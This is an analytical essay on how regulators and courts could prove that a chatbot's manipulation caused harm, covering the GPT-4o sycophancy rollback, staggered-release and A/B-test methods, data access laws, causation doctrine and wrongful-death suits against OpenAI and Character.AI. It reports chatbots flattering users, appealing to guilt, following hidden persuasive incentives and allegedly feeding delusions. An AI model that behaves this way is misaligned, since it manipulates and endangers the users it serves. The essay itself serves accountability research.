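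OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call". In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison, 2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The evidence that nobody intended this is unusually good. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

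A regulator could cite the episode as a real case where training on ratings probably helped to produce a manipulative technique by accident. She couldn't use it to show that the update harmed anyone, because OpenAI described the model's behaviour and not what users did as a result. The episode also weakens a defence the wellbeing company might raise, that its users rate the chatbot highly, because OpenAI's users liked the sycophantic model too.

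### Learning from a release or a withdrawal

Companies often release an update to some users before others, and sometimes withdraw it. A regulator can use this timing to estimate the update's effect even though nobody assigned it at random. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how behaviour changed among people who got the update with how it changed over the same period among people who didn't.

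Imagine that the wellbeing company introduces a version that appeals to guilt in Spain on 1 March, but not in Portugal until 1 April.

| Injured users who trained the next day | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (new version in March) | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Portugal (old version in both months) | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

The regulator would find a one-point gap between the countries if she looked only at March, and a four-point rise if she looked only at Spain. But training also rose by a point in Portugal, perhaps because of better weather, so she subtracts that point from Spain's rise and estimates an effect of three points.

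The estimate depends on parallel trends, meaning that training would have changed equally in both countries without the update. A large marathon in Madrid in April could break this assumption, because it would have given injured Spaniards another reason to keep training in March. The regulator should check whether training changed equally in both countries in earlier months. If it did, the assumption is more plausible, but something new in March could still have affected the two countries differently.

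She also needs to compare the same kinds of users before and after the update. If the new version annoys cautious users into deleting the app, the share of remaining users who train will rise even if guilt changes nobody's mind. And she can attribute the effect only to the update as a whole, which may also have added reminders or a friendlier tone.

If the gap between Spain and Portugal often shifts by two or three points from one month to the next, a three-point estimate from only these two countries is weak evidence, even with thousands of users in each. A release staggered across 30 regions would be much more convincing.

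Staggered releases can also mislead the regulator if the comparison country already has the new version, as Spain does when Portugal gets it in April. Suppose the effect in Spain is still growing, from three points to five, while the effect in Portugal goes from zero to three. Comparing the two changes would suggest an effect of only one point in Portugal (3 − 2). The regulator should compare Portugal with a country that still has the old version.

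Withdrawing the update provides a second test. If training in Spain falls back after the company removes it, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. If training doesn't fall, the update may still have had an effect, because people may have formed a habit.

The GPT-4o episode would be harder to analyse. The release took only two days to reach ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI altered the model's instructions before fully withdrawing the release. OpenAI could compare people who used GPT-4o that weekend with people who mainly used its other models, but the two groups probably differ in what they use ChatGPT for. An effect that took weeks to develop wouldn't appear.

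### Companies' own randomised tests

Many companies already run experiments that don't depend on the assumption of parallel trends. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its product and compares them with users who keep the old one. The assignment is random and the users and stakes are real, so the results are probably the strongest evidence that regulators have not yet used.

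A test that tracked the wrong outcomes can still be useful later. If OpenAI kept the conversations from its trial of the GPT-4o update, it could still count how often each version endorsed a rash plan and how often users later wrote that they had carried it out. A regulator should ask for the underlying data as well as the company's original conclusion.

Even a company with many users may have too few for a test. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of injured users who train takes about 3,840 injured users per group. If only 2% of users mention an injury, each group needs 192,000 users, and both groups together would need almost four times as many people as the wellbeing app has. A test on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have included about 5 million people.

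If a chatbot already uses a suspected harmful technique on every user, a regulator can ask the company to remove it for a randomly chosen half. This leaves nobody worse off than before, whereas she could hardly ask the company to try the technique on people who haven't yet encountered it. The company may also learn that it loses nothing by removing the technique for good.

The company could also randomise an invitation instead of the technique. It would offer everyone a "facts only" mode without appeals to guilt, and show a randomly chosen half of its injured users a message inviting them to switch it on. Suppose 30% of the invited users do so, compared with 10% of the others, and 11.6% of the invited users train through their injuries, compared with 12% of the others. The invitation led 20 more users in every hundred to switch, and those 20 must account for the whole difference of 0.4 percentage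 points. Switching therefore made them two percentage points less likely to train through their injuries (0.4 ÷ 0.20).

This calculation assumes that the invitation affects training only by getting people to switch. An invitation that mentions injuries might break that assumption by making users more careful even if they don't switch. The result also applies only to people who switch because of an invitation, and they may not be the ones most susceptible to guilt.

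The main drawback is that the trial would need about 102,000 injured users per group instead of 3,840, since so few people would change modes in response to the invitation. The company could instead make "facts only" the default for half of its users and still let everyone choose their mode. If this increased use of the mode by 60 percentage points, about 11,000 injured users per group would be enough.

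### What incident reports can establish

For its May 2026 review, the European Commission consulted the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an OECD database that uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly news stories. It listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half concerned matters outside the AI Act or covered by other EU laws, such as copyright disputes. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two thirds of those, about 750 reports, were potentially relevant to the Act's bans.

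These numbers can't show how common manipulation is, because nobody knows how many conversations they came from. Suppose the database has 20 reports about a chatbot with 100 million users and five about a chatbot with 1 million users. The first chatbot has four times as many reports, but the second has 25 times as many per user.

News coverage also favours famous companies and dramatic harms. Everyone can see a deepfake video of a politician, but a user whom a chatbot guilt-trips into running on a sore knee may never suspect the chatbot, let alone tell a journalist. A database built from news reports therefore probably misses unintended manipulation more often than most other harms.

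The Commission acknowledged that the reports were incomplete and not fully verified, and much of its analysis used phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions. Incident reports are a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, as reports of suspected side effects are in medicine. They can also help prove that a company had warning of a problem, but an absence of reports is not evidence that a chatbot is safe.

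### Who can demand the data

Outsiders can study a social media feed by looking at what it recommends, at least for public profiles. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that only the user and the provider can see a chatbot conversation. An outside auditor must therefore usually persuade users to donate their chats. People who donate may differ from those who don't, particularly if the chats are embarrassing. Companies can also share data voluntarily, but Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls how easily social media companies withdrew such access. Twitter ended free academic access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the following year.

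The AI Act gives national authorities the powers in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. They can require companies to hand over documents, data and technical information relevant to compliance. They can also obtain a product under a cover identity, which for a chatbot could mean opening an account as an injured runner. A company that supplies misleading information risks a separate fine. These powers are suited to obtaining logs and test results that already exist, but it is less clear whether an authority can make a company run a new experiment.

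The EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers vetted by a national authority request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

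Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that much about the designation is still unsettled. Researchers will presumably want private conversations and the results of A/B tests, and OpenAI may argue that the rules for a search engine don't cover this data. The wellbeing app and many companion apps are too small to be designated, since they have far fewer than the required 45 million monthly users in the EU.

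In the United States, the FTC (2025) sent unusually detailed information orders to seven companies with companion chatbots. The *Order to File a Special Report* requires monthly figures on how long people in each age group use the products, including the 95th percentile, which would show very heavy use that an average would miss. Companies must also describe their plans to lengthen conversations, their assessments of harm before and after release, and any safeguards they tested but rejected. The results of those tests could be very close to the evidence a regulator needs, because a safeguard that reduced harm in a randomised test would show both that the original product caused harm and that the company knew how to prevent some of it.

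The orders are part of a general study without a specific law enforcement purpose, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. In October 2026, the agency also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate consumer protection investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wants documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

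### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and the details can often identify them even after names are removed. This is a strong objection to handing over millions of transcripts, but a weak one to handing over the results of an A/B test. To estimate an effect on training, a regulator needs only the number of injured users in each group and how many of them trained.

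The regulator can also have the company classify conversations on its own computers and report only the totals, much as Sharma and colleagues did. Outsiders can't easily check the classifier, though, and in that study Claude was judging conversations with Claude. The regulator could write several hundred test conversations, some with appeals to guilt and some without, and have the company mix them in with the real ones. From the results on her test conversations, she could estimate the classifier's error rates without reading anyone's private messages. She would still need to read a few real transcripts before quoting them, preferably with the users' consent.

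Companies delete old conversations under privacy rules, which can also destroy evidence. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends over a year, since Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time. They found that disempowerment potential had increased, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started to leave ratings. A regulator who suspects a problem should therefore act early to order the company to preserve a random sample of conversations.

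An authority that has a duty of confidentiality should be able to see a company's instructions, reward signals and test results, even though a competitor could learn from them. Companies will object that these are trade secrets, but that only justifies restricting who else sees them. The FTC, for example, reports confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form. The objection is stronger against independent researchers, because they want to publish, and the Digital Services Act lets companies ask for a data request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets. However, the public can't check a finding that rests on secret data.

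A more serious worry is that companies will stop testing for manipulation if regulators can use the results against them. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update voluntarily, and its lawyers might advise against doing so again. A regulator can reduce this risk by treating a company that finds and fixes a problem more leniently than one that never looked. The European Commission's guidelines already allow this, since they take a provider's preventive measures into account.

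## Proving that a chatbot caused one person's decision

Suppose a user tells the wellbeing app's chatbot that her knee is sore, and it replies that she will be disappointed in herself if she stops. She goes running and tears a ligament. A regulator can fine the company on evidence about injured users in general, but if the runner sues for compensation, she has to show that she herself would have rested without that reply.

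In drug and chemical cases, American courts usually require proof of both general and specific causation. General causation means that a substance can cause a kind of harm in a population, and specific causation means that it caused that harm in a particular person. Parents who sued the maker of Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, could show that the mother had taken it and that the child was born with a defect. But birth defects also occur without the pill, and studies of large groups had not shown that it caused them. Requiring general causation makes juries less likely to mistake a sequence of events for a cause, while requiring specific causation keeps a company whose product injured a few people from having to compensate everyone with the same injury.

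A randomised trial of guilt-laden replies could establish general causation in the runner's case. Nobody can run such a trial on suicide, so bereaved families must rely on observational studies, experiments with milder outcomes and clinicians' experience.

Someone trying to prove that a chatbot caused one person's decision might argue that they don't need evidence of how chatbots affect people in general. In fraud cases, judges decide from letters and testimony whether a lie persuaded a particular buyer, without requiring an experiment on how lies affect buyers. A chatbot also influences people through words. The argument is fairly strong for a decision to go running, but weaker for a claim that a chatbot caused a psychosis, because that is a medical question.

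### From a group to one person

In the regulator's imagined trial, 12% of injured users trained when the chatbot appealed to guilt and 10% trained when it didn't. Of 1,000 people who received the appeals, 120 would train, about 20 more than would have trained without them. If we know only that the runner is one of the 120, and if guilt never deterred anyone from training, the chance that she would otherwise have rested is 20 in 120, or about 17%. That is well below the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts require.

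The general formula for the chance of causation is (R − 1) ÷ R, where R is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Here R is 1.2. If guilt doubled the rate, R would be 2 and the chance would be 50%, so any larger increase would make causation more likely than not. When the Bendectin case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

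But the formula gives only the lowest chance that the exposure was necessary for the harm. As with any such trial, the same totals could arise if guilt deterred some people and pushed more than 20 others into training. If it deterred 30 and pushed 50, the chance that it pushed the runner is 50 in 120, or 42%. In the extreme case, it pushed all 120, and the chance is 100%.

| Train without guilt | Train with guilt | Lowest chance that guilt was necessary | Highest chance |
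|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 6% | 31% |

With the rates in the first row, neither side can win on group data alone. The runner can't show a chance above 50% that guilt made her train, and the company can't show a chance below 50%. The runner would win if the appeals had tripled the rate of training. The company would win with the rates in the last row. Only 25 people in every hundred would have rested without the appeals, so guilt can have pushed at most 25 of the 80 who trained, which is less than half.

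The excess can also be too low when an exposure makes a harm happen sooner, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the 1980s. If guilt makes someone go for a run on the second day of a month-long trial instead of the twentieth, she counts as having trained in either case, even though the 18 days of rest might have saved her ligament.

These limits hold only if the groups are comparable, as randomisation makes them, and the measured rates are close to the true ones. The runner must also resemble the volunteers and have received similar appeals from a similar version of the chatbot. Finally, the trial must have measured the outcome she is suing over, because counting training sessions, for example, doesn't show how often a session tears a ligament.

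Some published effects are large enough to exceed the 50% mark. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 61.4% of people switched to a harmful purchase after talking to an agent with a hidden incentive, compared with 28.3% after talking to a neutral one. If those rates are accurate, at least 54% of the people who switched would not have done so with the neutral agent. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, donations rose from 12% to 15%, and the same calculation gives a minimum of only 20%. Researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both cases, so neither figure applies directly to a chatbot that nobody told to persuade.

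An average of 17% may also be wrong for almost everyone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users had told the chatbot that they felt bad about their bodies, and guilt affected only them, so that 30 of them trained instead of 10. Among the other 900, 90 would train with or without guilt, so the total is still 120. But the chance that guilt was necessary is at least 67% (20 in 30) for a runner from the small group, and may be zero for everyone else. Her case could therefore depend on an effect concentrated in a few users, which a trial can easily miss.

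### What the runner's own records can add

Suppose the runner starts with a 17% chance, or odds of 1 to 5, that guilt changed her mind. To get past even odds, she needs evidence that is more than five times as likely to exist if guilt changed her mind as if she would have run anyway. Say she texted a friend that morning that she would rest. If 60% of the users whom guilt pushed had sent such a text, and only 6% of those who would have trained anyway, the text would raise her odds tenfold, to 10 to 5, or a 67% chance. No judge will have these percentages, but the example shows roughly how strong her personal evidence has to be.

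The person's complete chat history is the obvious starting point. A drug leaves no comparable record of how it affected a patient. Excerpts are much less reliable, because each side will pick the passages that help it. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows what the conversations dwelt on, but not who raised the subject. The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted, which the full transcripts should confirm or refute.

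If the company has kept the version the runner used, an expert can also switch off its appeals to guilt and send it her messages again. This would show what a better chatbot might have written to her, but not what she would have done after reading it.

Timing helps when it separates the possible causes. If she left the house ten minutes after the reply, that fits her account, but she may have opened the running app because she was already about to run. Comparing her behaviour before and after an update can be more useful. If she rested the last three times her knee was sore with the old version and trained the next three times with the new one, habit is a poor explanation. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, make a broadly similar claim. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade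 to GPT-4o.

A specific suggestion can be stronger evidence than general encouragement. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication. If a patient's records matched an unusual schedule day by day, the match would prove that she followed the advice, because coincidence would be hard to believe. It would not prove that anything impaired her judgement, which a charge of manipulation requires but a product liability claim doesn't.

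A claim can succeed even if the harm had other causes. California juries ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only factor, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. A company also can't escape liability merely because the victim was unusually vulnerable. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. His illness might have caused the harm on its own, or it might have made him more susceptible to ChatGPT.

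Suits like these expose the claimant's private life. In the parallel litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, the parties have argued about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Defendants have a legitimate reason to raise it, since violence at home can damage teenagers' mental health regardless of what they see online.

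The runner's own testimony has limited value as evidence, because after tearing a ligament almost anyone would sincerely say that she would have rested if the chatbot had been honest with her. California's courts faced this problem in suits by patients whose doctors hadn't warned them of a risk. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the state's Supreme Court decided to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have chosen, because hindsight biases the patient's own answer. A similar test would make the runner's case less dependent on her memory, but it would also disadvantage people who are easier to influence than a prudent person.

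### Whether a court will hear the expert

Experts on causation often list the plausible causes of a harm and rule out as many as the evidence allows. After a suicide, they may reconstruct the person's state of mind from records and interviews, a method known as psychological autopsy. But experts can rarely rule out that the person would have made the same decision anyway.

A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely the field accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. California judges, following *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012),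 check whether the expert's material and reasoning support the opinion. Judges in some other states consider mainly whether the field generally accepts the method.

An expert who used a language model to estimate how far a conversation changed the runner's mind would struggle to meet any of these tests. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the typical error was at least 20 points on a 100-point scale. An expert who explained the trial results, then went through the runner's messages and training log, would have a better chance. The company could still object that using those records to infer what she would otherwise have done is guesswork.

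### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

By the start of December 2026, none of the main wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies had produced a finding on causation. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to a trial. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that it resulted from long, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and accepted that the chatbot was a product for claims about its design (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents families in these cases, notes that the judge also kept Google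 and Character.AI's two founders in the suit.

A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so this ruling did not establish that the chatbot had influenced Sewell. The parties had settled by January 2026, before any trial, so no court decided whether Character.AI caused his death. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 makes it less likely that a court will soon decide the question of causation in another case against the company.

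*Raine v. OpenAI* has not reached a trial either. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, stating that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a vulnerable person can be easier to influence, and a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

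San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped this case with 11 others in February. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's parents opposed it. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports a total of 33 suits by December, including the one over Mathias Habib's death. One judge can now decide the questions these cases share, above all whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service outside the strict rules of product liability.

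Grouping the cases can't settle specific causation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Each family will need its own evidence about one person's illness, plans and conversations. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of liability. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse.

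In a related dispute, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in federal court that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His mother's estate has a separate suit in state court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit merely because the state case existed, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the allegations are true.

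More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five private complaints in two days in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, and eight by states that mainly accuse OpenAI of false claims about safety. It could still be years before a jury decides whether a chatbot caused someone's decision, because the cases may settle first. In November, Snap ended a Los Angeles trial over social media by settling with two plaintiffs during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

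### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially. The runner would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was at fault. She might also be able to sue the developer of the underlying model, as the maker of a defective component.

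Under the Directive, damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. A torn ligament qualifies, and diagnosed depression could too. Distress without a recognised condition doesn't qualify, and neither does a purely financial loss, such as money that a chatbot persuaded someone to spend. A user whose judgement the chatbot impaired, but who suffered no qualifying damage, has no claim.

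Once the runner has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the company can ask for evidence from her in return. This is a considerable change in many European countries. American claimants already have broad rights to an opponent's documents. For example, in a suit by a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

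The Directive also contains several presumptions, which the company can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The runner could argue that the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a safety rule. If the court agreed, a regulator's finding against the company would help her greatly.

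A separate presumption covers causation. Once the runner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A torn ligament seems consistent with a chatbot that urges injured people to train, but the company would argue that runners also tear ligaments without using chatbots.

A broader presumption covers defect, causation or both. It applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be close to fully convinced, so having to show only that a link is "likely" would help claimants there considerably. It may make little difference where courts already accept whatever is more likely than not. A 17% chance isn't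 "likely" anywhere, so the runner would still need her text to her friend.

European judges may be more willing than American judges to find causation without population studies. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), decided under the EU's previous product liability directive, the Court of Justice considered a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court held that national judges could still infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the absence of any family history, but could not presume it automatically.

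The company's best defence may be that its chatbot merely gave bad advice. The Directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, which injured one of them. But unlike a newspaper that prints somebody else's advice, a chatbot is built to produce its own replies. A pattern of guilt-laden replies to injured users looks more like a software fault than like a single wrong fact. The Court has not yet decided how to distinguish bad information from defective software.

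### Who should carry the burden

| System | Who must prove causation | How the burden can move |
|---|---|---|
| American product liability | The claimant, to "more likely than not" | In California, a company must justify its design once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The claimant, to the national standard | The court can presume a defect, causation or both, and the company can rebut this |
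| EU AI Act ban | The authority, which needs a "plausible" link in the Commission's view | No presumption, but a company's safeguards can help its defence |

The main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the old versions of the model and the test results. It can also run randomised tests that no user could afford. National Law Review adds that nobody can trace a particular reply to a specific piece of programming, which makes a design defect hard to prove in the traditional way. American courts have occasionally shifted the burden for a similar reason. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a California hotel pool that lacked the lifeguard or warning sign required by law. Nobody saw how it happened, and a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the state's Supreme Court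 made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A chatbot company that deletes its logs after learning of an injury is in a similar position.

The argument against presuming causation is strongest where the effect is small. If guilt raises the share of users who train from 10% to 12% and deters nobody, it accounts for 20 of every 120 cases. A court that presumed causation would hold the company liable for all 120, unless the company could prove what each user would otherwise have done, which it usually can't. Companies might respond by refusing to discuss injuries, and users would lose good advice along with the bad. The claimant also holds most of the evidence about other causes, such as medical records and conversations with friends.

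But under the ordinary rule, every user has to show a chance above 50%, so if users have only the group data, the company pays for none of the 20 cases it caused. Courts could avoid both errors by awarding each of the 120 users one sixth of her loss. The total would be about right, although 100 people would receive money for something the chatbot didn't do and 20 would receive far too little. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted proportional liability of this kind in the case of a worker whose lung cancer could have come from asbestos or from smoking.

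It therefore seems reasonable to make the company bear the burden of proof on what it knows or could have recorded, including how the chatbot behaved and whether a safer version was available. The case for making the company prove what went on in the runner's mind is much weaker, unless it destroyed the transcript that would have helped her prove it.
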